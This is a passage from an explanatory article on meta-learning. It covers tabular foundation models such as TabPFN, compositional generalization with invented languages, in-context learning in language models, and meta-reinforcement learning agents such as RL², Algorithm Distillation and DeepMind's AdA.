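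TabPFN-3.5 has since reduced both weaknesses. It ranks first overall on BeyondArena, although tuned neural networks of an older kind still do better on large tables, new groups and predictions about the future. On tables with up to 100,000 rows, it matches the best older methods for new groups and predictions about the future. For some of the grouped datasets, Prior Labs gave its models the column that identifies the group. The benchmark's standard procedure removes that column, so the methods were not compared under quite the same conditions on those datasets.

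A model with a good prior can still do worse when the data changes between learning and use. In *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026) tested nine of these models on three datasets. In one, the models learned to predict high lead levels in children's blood from households at one level of poverty, then made predictions for households at another. In a second, they predicted whether people voted, with the southern United States left out of the training data. Scores fell by 0.003 to 0.060, on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model 1. The drop was largest for the lead predictions and smallest for the voting predictions. Loza and colleagues conclude that training on real tables gives no protection, but they misclassify TabPFN as trained on real data, so their results can't settle that question.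 They also tested only foundation models, so the results don't show whether boosted trees would have lost more or less.

Medical data gives mixed results even when the population is not deliberately changed. In *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026), TabPFN-3 scored 0.842 on a diabetes dataset and XGBoost 0.828, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. On two collections of intensive-care records, XGBoost led by more than that variation, with 0.819 to 0.792 on MIMIC and 0.792 to 0.759 on eICU. *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions* reports the result in its title from another comparison on health records. Someone with data on a few hundred patients should probably try TabPFN first, but with a large hospital database it makes sense to run boosted trees as well.

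### Instructions in an invented language

Language suits meta-learning for the same reason tables do. A new word can mean anything, so the learner has to work out its meaning from examples. Once people know a word, they can also combine it with others straight away, so a child who learns the word "skip" understands "skip backwards" without a separate lesson. In the 1980s the philosophers Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks lack this ability, and networks with ordinary training continued to do badly on tests of it.

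Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, trained a small transformer to do it. Their test uses nonsense words that stand for coloured circles or for operations on them:

- "dax" means a red circle, "wif" a green one and "lug" a blue one.
- "fep" repeats the previous colour three times, so "dax fep" is red, red, red.
- "blicket" alternates the colours on either side, so "wif blicket dax" is green, red, green.
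- "kiki" swaps the order of what comes before and after it, so "dax kiki lug" is blue, red.

The learner gets 14 examples and no explanation of the rules, and then has to carry out ten new instructions. One is "wif blicket dax kiki lug". The part before "kiki" gives green, red, green and the part after it gives blue. "Kiki" swaps the order of the two parts, so the answer is blue, green, red, green.

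Lake and Baroni trained their network on 100,000 small languages with randomly generated meanings and rules, excluding the test language. A word that meant red in one language could stand for an operation in another, so the network had to learn to work out meanings from examples instead of remembering them. Its weights stayed fixed during the test.

The 25 people in the experiment gave the right sequence 80.7% of the time, and the network 82.4%. The scores are close partly because Lake and Baroni wanted to model human behaviour, including mistakes, so they trained the network on a mixture of correct answers and typical human errors in roughly the proportions that people had produced. In the best training run, the network's most probable answer was correct for all ten instructions, which is better evidence of what the method can do than the 82.4% score.

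They also used two existing tests, SCAN and COGS, in which a network translates English commands or sentences into symbols. Here they made extra training tasks by swapping the meanings of words. The same type of network then had these error rates with ordinary training and with meta-learning:

| Test | Ordinary training | Meta-learning |
|---|---|---|
| SCAN: new verb, "jump", from one example | 99.27% | 0.22% |
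| SCAN: "around right" in new combinations | 51.13% | 0.04% |
| SCAN: "opposite right" in new combinations | 100% | 0.06% |
| COGS: new words and word combinations | 6.08% | 0.87% |

But the meta-trained network got every answer wrong when SCAN required longer outputs than in training, and when COGS used new and more complex sentence structures. In the coloured-circle test, by contrast, it usually coped with outputs longer than any of the 14 examples. Lake and Baroni explain that the network can handle an instruction very different from the examples it has just received, provided that earlier training tasks required the same kind of generalization. Swapping word meanings gave the network practice with new words but not with longer sentences.

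Later work weakened the case for special training. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning in humans and neural networks* confirms that meta-learning can produce this ability, and reports that it also appears in large language models trained on ordinary text rather than on thousands of small invented languages. Those models were, however, trained on far more data.

### A prior over languages

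McCoy and Griffiths (2025), in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, started from an existing prior over formal languages, which are sets of strings that follow a rule. For example, the rule "an A, then one or more Cs, then an F or a B" allows ACF, ACB, ACCF and so on. The prior makes languages with short rules more probable. A Bayesian program with a prior of this kind could learn many languages from ten examples or fewer, but it took between a minute and seven days per language and could not handle a large body of English.

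To transfer the prior to a neural network, McCoy and Griffiths drew 25,000 languages from it and used MAML to find suitable starting weights. They used an LSTM, a recurrent network, to predict the next symbol in a string. They then tested it on the same 56 languages as the Bayesian program. The meta-trained network needed nearly as few examples as the Bayesian program and learned each language in at most five minutes. An identical network with random starting weights needed about ten times as many examples to do equally well.

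The network could also learn from 8.6 million words of English that parents spoke to children. It did better than the ordinary network on some points of grammar, including phrases nested inside phrases, so a prior built from strings of letters helped somewhat with a real language. *Distilling Symbolic Priors for Concept Learning into Neural Networks* uses the same approach to give a network a prior for learning concepts.

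*Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"* (Well, Tarshish and colleagues, August 2026) argued that the network had acquired only a good starting point, not a Bayesian prior. Nothing in the LSTM's training on a new language keeps it near its starting weights, whereas a Bayesian learner weighs its prior against the data however long it runs.

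Suppose that in the insect example, a model's estimate of the average length starts at 10 cm, the average across species, and each training step closes half of the remaining gap to the measured mean of 14.3 cm. After three steps the estimate is 13.8 cm, which matches the Bayesian answer. After ten it is 14.3 cm, and the prior has almost no influence. A good starting point and early stopping can therefore have the same effect as a prior, but only if the number of steps is right. *Recasting Gradient-Based Meta-Learning as Hierarchical Bayes* (2018) shows that the equivalence is exact for simple linear models. McCoy and Griffiths relied on this connection when they chose MAML.

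Well and colleagues tested this by training the network for longer. McCoy and Griffiths had made between 6 and 15 passes through each small training set. After about 50 more passes, the network predicted the training strings better but new strings worse. The effect was clearest in languages where few test strings had appeared in training.

They also objected to the scoring, which counted only the 25 most frequent strings of each language. In the language whose strings are some number of As followed by the same number of Bs, those are mostly short strings already in the network's training data. After 1,000 training examples, with at most 16 As, the network had a perfect score. But it correctly predicted where the string should end only up to 38 As, while the Bayesian program had learned the rule and could handle any number. With 100,000 examples, containing up to 37 As, the network's limit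 was still only 45. In the same experiments, though, the network was right for up to 51 As after just ten examples, none with more than four. It had clearly started with something useful for counting, even if that was not the exact rule.

This criticism doesn't undermine the tenfold saving, because both LSTMs were trained and scored in the same way. It does limit what the saving covers, since the network quickly learned the common strings of a language but often failed to learn the rule behind them.

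*Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors* (2025) adds a theoretical reason for caution. MAML finds the starting weights that best suit a particular network, and these need not correspond to the prior its designers intended. There is stronger reason to expect prior-data fitted networks to learn the intended prior. Their outer loop shapes the entire learning procedure, while MAML's only chooses the starting weights for a fixed procedure, and their loss is lowest when their predictions match those of the intended prior.

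### How much the designers supplied

The formal-language experiments most clearly separate the effect of the prior from the effect of the method that uses it. The Bayesian program and the meta-trained network had similar priors and needed similar numbers of examples, while the same network without the prior needed ten times as many. Nearly all of the data saving therefore came from the human-written assumption that short rules are more likely. Meta-learning put that assumption into a network that could apply it quickly and could also learn from English.

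Nobody can run the exact Bayesian calculation over all those diagrams of cause and effect, so TabPFN's predictions for tables can't be compared with it. The designers chose what kinds of table to train TabPFN on, but they didn't tell it how to predict from one. In training, it learned a method that handles missing values, irrelevant columns and curved relationships together, and that method beats algorithms that experts had refined for decades. The invented tables contained no facts about medicine or chemistry, so TabPFN's advantage on small datasets comes from better general assumptions and better use of the rows. It does need fewer examples, and each user needs little computation because one training run serves every table within TabPFN's limits.

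People are still improving those assumptions by hand. After BeyondArena showed where foundation models were weak, Prior Labs adjusted its table generator to produce more wide tables, columns with many categories and grouped data. It also roughly quadrupled the size of the network, so the new generator can't account for all of the improvement in version 3.5. Other developers add different kinds of tables. Mitra, one of the models that Loza and colleagues tested, mixes in tables made by decision trees, and *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) lists a variant of TabPFN that continues its training on real tables. Reports on these models give the computing time but not the years of expert work on the generators, which would be the larger expense for anyone starting in a new field.

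Training on invented tasks is practical for tables because one generator can cover a large share of the tables people use. A program that invents realistic legal disputes or management problems would be much harder to write, and a network trained on poor imitations would learn the wrong prior.

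## Language models that learn from examples in the prompt

Language models train on text that people have already written, including millions of documents about law and management, instead of on invented tasks. They too can learn from examples in their input. This ability, called in-context learning, became widely known in 2020 with OpenAI's GPT-3.

### What GPT-3 could do in 2020

GPT-3 was a transformer with 175 billion weights, ten times as many as any comparable model before it. At the time, researchers usually adapted a language model to a new task by fine-tuning it on thousands of labelled examples or more. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) left the weights fixed and put everything about the task into the prompt, the text the model receives as input. A zero-shot prompt contains only an instruction, such as a request to translate English into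 French. A one-shot prompt adds one worked example, and a few-shot prompt adds as many as fit, usually 10 to 100.

| | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-knowledge questions (TriviaQA) | 64.3% | 68.0% | 71.2% |
| Removing symbols inserted between the letters of a word | 8.3% | 45.4% | 67.2% |
| Restoring a word spelled backwards | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.4% |

Example questions can't teach a model the answers to other trivia questions, so the seven-point gain on TriviaQA must come from something else, such as showing what form an answer should take. The improvement from examples looks much more like learning when the task is to remove symbols from a word, turning "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n" back into "succession". GPT-3 could rarely do this from an instruction alone, and Brown and colleagues thought such an artificial task was unlikely to appear in the training text. But few-shot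 prompting did not help GPT-3 with reversed words.

GPT-3 also got all the two-digit additions right in few-shot tests, and 80.2% of the three-digit ones. Brown and colleagues searched the training text for 2,000 of the three-digit problems and found only 17, so GPT-3 had not simply memorised the answers.

GPT-3 needed fewer than eight examples per task to beat a fine-tuned version of BERT-Large, an older model, on a collection of language tests called SuperGLUE. However, BERT-Large was hundreds of times smaller, so the comparison doesn't show how much of GPT-3's lead came from learning in the prompt. GPT-3 had also been trained on far more text than a person encounters in a lifetime.

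### An outer loop that nobody designed

Suppose a news article introduces a small company called Velmar Holdings. The name appears nowhere else in the training text, so the weights can't contain anything about it. A network that makes use of the first paragraph will still do better at predicting the words of the fifth. Pretraining rewards this, because it adjusts the weights $\theta$ to reduce the loss on each word $x_t$ given all the words before it:

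$$\sum_t -\log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

The next-token loss that trains a language model is almost the same as the loss that trains a prior-data fitted network, with the earlier text in place of the labelled rows. Each document acts as a small task with its own names, subject and style. These tasks come from whatever people happened to write, so nobody chose their distribution. Brown and colleagues describe pretraining as the outer loop and adaptation within the prompt as the inner loop.

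Not all training data produces in-context learning. Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, trained small transformers on sequences of Omniglot characters. Each sequence had eight labelled characters, followed by one whose label the network had to predict. A character usually kept the same label throughout training, so the network could either memorise labels in its weights or look back at the earlier pairs. The test used two new characters, with four examples each and randomly assigned labels, so memorised labels did not help.

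Networks learned to use earlier examples in the sequence when the training data was bursty, meaning that a character which appeared once in a sequence tended to appear there again. They also needed a large number of rare characters, and did better with 1,600 characters than with 100. Giving each character several possible labels, but only one in any given sequence, also helped. Ordinary text has similar properties. A surname can occur ten times in one article and not at all in the next thousand, and "bank" means different things in different documents.

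Most of these changes also made the networks worse at memorising. Some networks that began by looking back shifted towards memorised labels as training went on. Chan and colleagues could get both abilities in one network by making some classes much more common than others:

$$\text{frequency of the } r\text{-th most common class} \;\propto\; \frac{1}{r^{\alpha}}$$

With $\alpha = 0$, all classes are equally common, and the network relied only on examples earlier in the sequence. With $\alpha = 1$, the tenth most common class appears a tenth as often as the most common one, and the network both memorised the common classes and learned new ones from the sequence. Word frequencies in natural languages also follow this pattern, with $\alpha$ near 1. This suggests that text may encourage both kinds of learning in language models, but the networks tested were small and classified drawings, and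 the best value of $\alpha$ may differ under other training conditions.

### How a model uses the examples

There are three main explanations of in-context learning. The first is that a particular mechanism copies patterns, the second is that the model's answer is a Bayesian estimate, and the third is that the network carries out a form of gradient descent as it processes the prompt. These explanations are partly compatible, since the second describes the answer and the other two describe ways to compute it.

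**Induction heads.** A transformer contains many attention heads, which move information from earlier positions in the text to later ones. An induction head completes repeated patterns. If the text contains "Velmar Holdings" and later "Velmar" again, the head makes the model more likely to predict "Holdings" next. It works together with a head in an earlier layer, which attaches to each word a record of the word before it. At the second "Velmar", the induction head finds the position whose record is "Velmar" and copies the word there, "Holdings". This works for any pair of words, including random ones.

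For *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), Olsson, Elhage and colleagues studied 34 transformers during training. They measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicted the 500th token of a text than the 50th (a token is a word or part of one). Most of this improvement appeared in a short period early in training, when the induction heads formed. When they changed the architecture so that the heads formed at a different point, the improvement appeared at that point too. Disabling the heads in small models removed much of their in-context learning.

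For large models, their evidence was mainly correlational. Literal copying can't explain translation or sentiment labelling, so they proposed that the same heads also match items that are similar but not identical. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tests pretrained models more directly. Disabling the induction heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights to guessing on artificial token sequences, and badly hurt the performance of one with 3 billion. Disabling the same number of other heads had little effect. But induction heads are best at repeating token sequences, so this doesn't settle how models handle more abstract tasks. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) identifies a distinct group, called function vector heads, which carry a summary of the task that the examples demonstrate.

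**Bayesian inference.** In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) start from the fact that a document usually keeps to one subject. To predict the next words well, a model has to infer a hidden "concept" that explains the text so far. Given a prompt of labelled film reviews, it can infer the concept that the examples share and apply it to the next review. Xie and colleagues showed this effect in networks trained on a small artificial dataset. Recurrent networks also learned in context on that dataset, whereas those that Chan and colleagues tested never did better than guessing, so the advantage of transformers depends on the data.

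There is a way to test whether real models behave like this. For the earlier coins with heads rates of 90% or 10%, the Bayesian prediction after one head was 82% for the second flip, and it is the same for the third. If the second flip is heads, the prediction for the third rises to 89%, and if it is tails, the prediction falls to 50%. The average has to stay where it was:

$$0.82 \times 0.89 + 0.18 \times 0.50 \approx 0.82$$

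Under exact Bayesian inference, imagining data that hasn't arrived can't change expectations on average. This requirement is called the martingale property. *AutoElicit* (2024) cites work from the same year that found large language models violate it and concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian. The violation rules out exact Bayesian inference in the models tested, but they may still come close to it on some tasks, as TabPFN's predecessors did.

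**Gradient descent in the activations.** The activations are the temporary numbers that a network computes while it processes an input. Suppose the prompt contains the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), and the model has to predict the output for 3. A simple learner would assume $\hat{y} = wx$, start at $w = 0$ and take one gradient step on half the summed squared error:

$$L(w) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i (w x_i - y_i)^2, \qquad \left.\frac{dL}{dw}\right|_{w=0} = -\sum_i x_i y_i = -(1 \times 2 + 2 \times 4) = -10$$

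With a step size of 1/5, the weight moves from 0 to 2, and the prediction for 3 is 6. An attention layer can reach the same answer without computing $w$. It multiplies the new input by each example input, which gives 3 and 6, and uses these products to weight the example outputs:

$$\hat{y} = \tfrac{1}{5}\big[(1 \times 3) \times 2 + (2 \times 3) \times 4\big] = \tfrac{1}{5}(6 + 24) = 6$$

von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, proved this equivalence for a simplified attention layer. They then trained such layers on freshly generated regression problems, and the layers gave nearly the same predictions as gradient descent. Training also has to find the step size. The value 1/5 is perfect here only because $1^2 + 2^2 = 5$. With the examples (1, 2) and (3, 6) it would give $w = 4$ and a prediction of 12, twice the right answer. The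 trained layers had settled on a step size that worked well on average across the training problems, so the outer loop had tuned the inner one.

*Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) disputes the details, arguing that trained transformers use a faster method that accounts for the curvature of the loss. Both results come from transformers trained specifically on regression.

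Evidence from ordinary language models is less favourable. *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (Shen, Mishra and Khashabi, 2023) compared in-context learning with gradient descent in LLaMa-7B, a model trained on natural text. A gradient step that uses all the examples at once gives the same result whatever their order, but changing their order in the prompt changed the model's answers. The two processes also altered its output probabilities in different ways. The proof needs weight matrices in which more than 99.99% of some entries are zero, and LLaMa's have far fewer zeros. These results rule out a simple equivalence, though a model could still use something like gradient descent in some of its layers.

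The explanations are hard to tell apart partly because different learning methods can make the same predictions. Yao and colleagues prove that, under restrictive assumptions, adjusting a model's parameters to a case and routing the case through a fixed model both amount to kernel ridge regression. This older method predicts from known examples based on how similar they are to the new one, much as the attention layer did with the inputs 1, 2 and 3.

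### Recognising a task or learning one

Brown and colleagues left open whether GPT-3 learned new tasks from its prompts or recognised tasks it had already learned in pretraining. They thought the answer varied by task, since the ability to translate must come from pretraining but unscrambling words might be learned from the prompt. If a model only recognises tasks, the examples in a prompt only help it identify which task to do, and it can't do anything that pretraining hasn't prepared it for.

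Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, found evidence that models use the examples in a prompt to recognize a task they already know. They replaced the correct labels in few-shot prompts with random ones, so that a positive film review might be labelled "negative". Across a dozen models, including GPT-3, accuracy on classification and multiple-choice tasks barely fell. The examples still helped by showing the possible labels, the kind of text and the format.

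Experiments with random labels don't show that models are unable to learn from labels, because random labels contain no rule to learn. When the examples are useless, it is sensible to rely on the ordinary meanings of "positive" and "negative". Reversing every label is a better test, because it creates a consistent rule that contradicts pretraining. Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023) found in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* that small models mostly kept to the usual meanings, while the largest ones followed the reversed labels much of the time. Large models could also learn from arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar". They were therefore using the pairing of inputs and labels, although reversing a familiar distinction is very different from learning an unfamiliar one.

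In *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023) tested how far this ability extends. They trained transformers on several families of mathematical functions, such as linear functions and sine waves. Given a few points from a new function in one of these families, the networks could identify its family and predict the function almost as well as a network trained on that family alone. The networks did badly on functions outside the families, including combinations of functions from two families they had learned separately.

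Other small-scale results are more encouraging. Chan and colleagues' networks did almost as well on new characters as on those from training, and *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), a survey, describes work in which transformers handled classes of function absent from pretraining. But a new character is a new instance of a familiar kind of task, while a combination of two function families requires a kind of output the network was never trained to produce. Large language models train on a much wider mixture of tasks, which leaves far fewer tasks outside it, and experiments with a handful of function families can't show where the limits of that mixture are.

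### A grammar book, thousands of examples and unfamiliar manuals

Tanzer, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book*, tested large models on Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence online. They gave the models a grammar written by a field linguist, a word list and a few hundred translated sentences. They scored each translation by how many short runs of letters it shared with a reference translation. The best model scored 44.7 from Kalamang into English and 45.8 from English into Kalamang. A person who had learned from the same materials scored 51.6 and 57.0.

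Those models could fit only parts of the book into their prompts. In 2024 Google's Gemini 1.5 could fit the whole book, and its developers reported that it translated from English into Kalamang about as well as the person had. This is one of the clearest cases of a model learning a substantial new skill from its prompt.

Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?*, separated the grammar book's explanations from its translated example sentences and found that almost all of the benefit came from the sentences. The model had still learned to translate a language it hardly knew, from far less text than ordinary translation systems use, but mainly by generalising from the examples rather than applying the linguist's explanations. Newer models may also have trained on the grammar book, which is freely available online.

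Longer prompts also allowed many more examples. GPT-3's prompts held about 2,000 tokens, while Gemini 1.5 could accept a million. In *Many-Shot In-Context Learning*, Agarwal, Singh and colleagues (2024) gave Gemini 1.5 hundreds or thousands of examples, and accuracy on many tasks kept rising well beyond the few-shot range. With enough examples, the model could learn reversed labels, which it had failed to do with only a few. But learning from a thousand examples is no longer few-shot learning, and someone has to collect the examples. The model must also process them again for each new prompt, unless the developer stores the intermediate results or trains the knowledge into the weights.

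Much paid work depends more on a manual or a set of rules than on solved examples. *CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can learn from such material, using 500 collections of it and 1,899 tasks. Experts spent about 20 hours on each collection. They invented legal systems and programming languages, altered existing documents, or used very specialised sources. The text contained all the necessary information, unlike the games of ARC-AGI-3, where a player must discover the rules by acting. Without the material, a model solved less than 1% of the tasks.

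When given the material, the ten models tested solved 17.2% on average. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 did best, at 23.7%, followed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 21.1%. These scores date from February 2026, and companies have released much stronger models since then. More reasoning before each answer raised GPT-5.1's score by only 2.5 points, and its successor, GPT-5.2, scored lower, at 18.1%.

The grading makes the scores look worse. Each task had 16.6 requirements on average, and an answer that missed any of them failed. If a model met each requirement independently 92% of the time, it would pass only about a quarter of the tasks. A third or more of the failed answers had format errors, which are not really failures to learn. In most of the failed answers, though, the model had ignored or misapplied something in the material.

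In one task, Google's Gemini 3 Pro was given the manual for a fictional drone delivery system and asked for an urgent delivery of hazardous goods using a command that didn't exist. It correctly rejected the command, but its alternative plan left out the required request for airspace clearance and didn't specify the drone or the destination. The model had picked up separate facts from the manual but hadn't combined them into a correct procedure.

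Scores depended heavily on what the models had to learn. GPT-5.1 solved over 40% of the tasks that required applying supplied legal rules, 31.1% of those that required finding patterns in experimental data, and 16.8% of those that used observational data. The broader category of discovery and simulation was the hardest, and all ten models together averaged 11.8% on it. As in the experiments with function families, working out an unfamiliar rule was harder than using one stated in the text.

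Reorganising the material has not helped much so far. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (July 2026) reports that twelve existing methods gave limited gains on CL-bench over putting the full text in the prompt. Its analysis also indicates that the requirements were fair, since 95.5% could be traced to the task or the supplied material, usually to an explicit statement, and 0.4% clearly could not.

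### Adding a designed outer loop

Pretraining provides an outer loop by accident, so adding a deliberate one might improve adaptation further. Byrne, Dylan and colleagues tried this for personalisation in *Prompt-Space Meta-Learning Does Not Transfer Across Users* (September 2026), treating each user as a task. The inner loop used a written instruction to turn a user's past choices into a short profile, which went into the prompt. The outer loop rewrote that instruction over many rounds, using results from 40 users, and chose the version that performed best on 30 others. The weights of the language model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, never changed.

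They tested the final instruction on 200 new users. The two tasks were to predict which category a user would give a news article and to predict a product rating from 1 to 5. As a control, they repeated the outer loop with the training users' histories swapped, so that each profile described the wrong person.

| | News category, accuracy | Rating, average error |
|---|---|---|
| No personal information | 64.5% | 0.500 |
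| Original instruction | 77.5% | 0.400 |
| Instruction after meta-learning | 76.5% | 0.425 |
| Instruction after meta-learning on swapped histories | 74.0% | 0.425 |
| 20 of the user's own past examples | 79.0% | 0.250 |

Meta-learning did not improve on the instruction it started from, and training on the right people's histories was not clearly better than training on the wrong people's. Byrne and colleagues conclude that the outer loop's score didn't reward fitting a profile to the right person. They compared correct and swapped histories among the 30 validation users and found a 3.3 percentage point difference in accuracy. The uncertainty interval ran from −5.0 to 11.7 points, so the comparison could easily have missed a useful difference. The experiment also used only one language model and one method of rewriting instructions, so its support for the general claim in the title is narrow.

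The advantage of raw examples is much better established, at least for ratings, where they produced far lower error than any profile. Twenty ratings show what a person gives four stars and what they give five, which a short profile might reduce to a note that the person is a generous reviewer. The model could use that detail without extra meta-learning, and it needed one call per answer instead of two.

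## Agents that learn new environments by trial and error

In the experiments described so far, someone else had collected the examples. An agent in an unfamiliar game or building has to collect its own, and its actions determine what it sees. In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment and receives rewards, such as points in a game. Training then makes the agent more likely to repeat actions that led to more reward.

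Learning a new environment by trial and error usually takes an enormous number of attempts. In *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) noted that the best Atari agents of the time needed nearly 40 days of non-stop play to master one game, while a human player needed two hours. They attributed this to the lack of a good prior, since each agent started from nothing. Their remedy was meta-reinforcement learning, which trains one agent on many environments and gives it several attempts at each. The agent keeps its memory from one attempt to the next, and the outer loop trains it to maximize its total score over all of them. A first attempt that scores nothing can therefore still be useful, if what the agent learns improves the later ones.

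### Learning to explore

The simplest test is a bandit problem, named after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine. Suppose an agent has ten pulls to divide between two machines. Machine A always pays 60 cents. Machine B pays a dollar on every pull in half of the tasks and nothing in the other half, and the agent can find out which only by trying it.

If the outer loop rewarded only a single pull, the agent would learn to choose A, which pays 60 cents against an average of 50 for B. Over ten pulls, A pays $6.00. An agent that tries B first makes $10.00 in half of the tasks. In the other half it earns nothing on the first pull and $5.40 from A on the remaining nine, so it averages $7.70. Training on the ten-pull total therefore teaches the agent to try B first, remember the result and act on it. The agent stores this strategy in its weights and what B paid in the current task in its memory.

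The best strategy depends on the task distribution. If B paid out in only one task in ten, trying it first would make $5.86 on average, against $6.00 for never trying it. The best agent would therefore never try B, even in a task where it pays a dollar every time. With a hundred pulls instead of ten, exploring would be worthwhile again, at $63.46 against $60.00. *Learning Not to Learn* (2020) describes both strategies in networks trained on a similar two-armed bandit. Some learned to explore, while others acquired a fixed preference for the predictable machine.

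Duan and colleagues used 5, 10 or 50 machines, each with its own random chance of paying out one point. They compared their recurrent network with methods that mathematicians had designed for exactly this problem. The scores are average total points:

| | Random choice | Best hand-designed method | RL² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 machines, 10 pulls | 5.0 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| 10 machines, 100 pulls | 49.9 | 82.8 | 83.5 |
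| 50 machines, 500 pulls | 249.6 | 463.7 | 438.9 |

In the hardest case, RL² did worse than the Gittins index, the best hand-designed method there. But the same type of network matched the index when trained to copy its choices. The network was therefore capable of a better learning strategy than the one it had acquired, and the weak point was the outer loop, which trains the network.

### Copying an algorithm from its records

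Copying is also the basis of Algorithm Distillation, which Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, applied to harder tasks. They ran an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm on thousands of tasks and saved everything it did, from its first clumsy attempts to its last good ones. They then trained a transformer to predict each action $a_t$ from the current observation $o_t$ and the history $h_{t-1}$ of earlier observations, actions and rewards:

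$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \log P_\theta(a_t \mid h_{t-1},\, o_t)$$

The training loss is the same as a language model's, with actions in place of words. Because the recorded agent keeps improving, the transformer can predict the agent's next action well only if it infers how skilled the agent is so far and how it is about to improve. In a new task, the transformer takes its own earlier attempts as the history and improves on them while its weights stay fixed.

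In one task, Dark Key-to-Door, the agent has to find an invisible key and then an invisible door on a 9-by-9 grid. Fewer than 2,000 of the 6,561 possible pairs of positions appeared in training, but the transformer still became nearly optimal in testing. It matched RL² on the grid tasks and came within 13% of it in a 3D maze. A transformer trained only on records of expert play mostly failed to improve, and so did versions whose input held only a fraction of an attempt. Near-optimal learning required a history of two to four attempts.

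The transformer learned from fewer attempts than the algorithm it copied. When Laskin and colleagues kept only every tenth attempt from the records, each step in the training data covered ten attempts' worth of progress, and the transformer learned to improve at closer to that pace. This was still not few-shot learning in the usual sense, because the tests allowed up to 1,000 attempts on the grid tasks and 160 in the maze. The training data was also large, with 2,000 complete learning runs for the grid tasks and 4,000 for the maze.

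The most interesting result came from a bandit with ten machines. The good machines were odd-numbered 95% of the time in training and even-numbered 95% of the time in testing. RL² did well on tasks like those in training but badly on the reversed ones. The transformer did nearly as well on the reversed tasks as UCB, the hand-designed algorithm it had copied. This is probably because UCB doesn't use the machines' numbers, so the transformer learned from UCB's records a way of searching that works whichever machines are good. RL² was rewarded for whatever worked on the training tasks, including favoring odd-numbered machines.

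### DeepMind's Adaptive Agent

The largest test of meta-reinforcement learning from scratch is the Adaptive Agent, or AdA, which Bauer, Baumli and colleagues (2023) described in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*. It acts in XLand, a simulated 3D world of coloured cubes, spheres and pyramids, which it sees through a first-person camera. Each task has a goal and some rules, often hidden, about what happens when objects meet. In one task, the agent has to hold a black cube, which it must first create by bringing the right objects together. A wrong combination destroys objects it needs. Each attempt lasts 10 to 40 seconds, then the world resets but the agent keeps its memory.

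XLand's rules allow at least $10^{40}$ tasks, and the developers drew a pool of 25 billion for training. Most random tasks are too easy or too hard to teach anything, so the training software kept picking those at the edge of the agent's ability, which strongly improved the results. A smaller network that served as AdA's teacher trained for 25 billion steps, and then AdA trained for 100 billion. Together, that is more than 500 years of play at the agent's 7.5 observations a second. The training took five weeks on 64 of Google's AI chips, and AdA was still improving at the end.

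On 1,000 new tasks from the same generator, extra attempts raised AdA's score in over 80% of cases. The second attempt brought the largest gain. Scores kept rising up to the thirteenth attempt, then levelled off because training had never included more than six attempts per task. A version trained with up to 24 attempts and a longer memory could keep improving for more than half an hour.

For the human comparison, 100 people played 30 tasks that the developers had designed by hand, with between one and eight attempts at each. The median scores of people and AdA rose at about the same rate, and AdA's rose at least as steeply over the first few attempts. Some players complained of lag, which may have lowered their scores. The players had practised on just 23 XLand tasks, but they had a lifetime of experience with real objects. That experience helped them solve a task that AdA couldn't, in which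 two objects are destroyed if the player touches them, so the player has to push them together with a third. Using one object to move another is extremely rare in XLand, so AdA had hardly any prior for it.

Agents adapted less well when their training tasks were less varied. Networks trained on a pool of 200 million tasks scored lower on new tasks than networks of the same size trained on a pool of 25 billion, and the larger network lost more. In a second experiment, the developers kept the number of tasks about the same but replaced 4,000 different landscapes with one empty room and 5,000 starting arrangements of the objects. With varied landscapes, larger networks did better, at least up to 75 million weights in the transformer, but in the empty room performance began to fall beyond 42 million. The two sets of agents had different teachers, so the landscapes may not explain the whole difference,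 but hundreds of millions of tasks appear not to be enough if they are too much alike.

### Several attempts for a language model

AdA learned to see, move and experiment from scratch, but a language model already knows a lot about games and puzzles, so the outer loop might only need to teach it to use its own failures. In *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models on five text games: rock-paper-scissors, Minesweeper, Hangman, Wordle and Blackjack. A model had three attempts at the same puzzle, with a record of the earlier ones in its prompt, and its reward was the number of attempts that succeeded. Training took only 100 weight updates and used 512 puzzles from each game.

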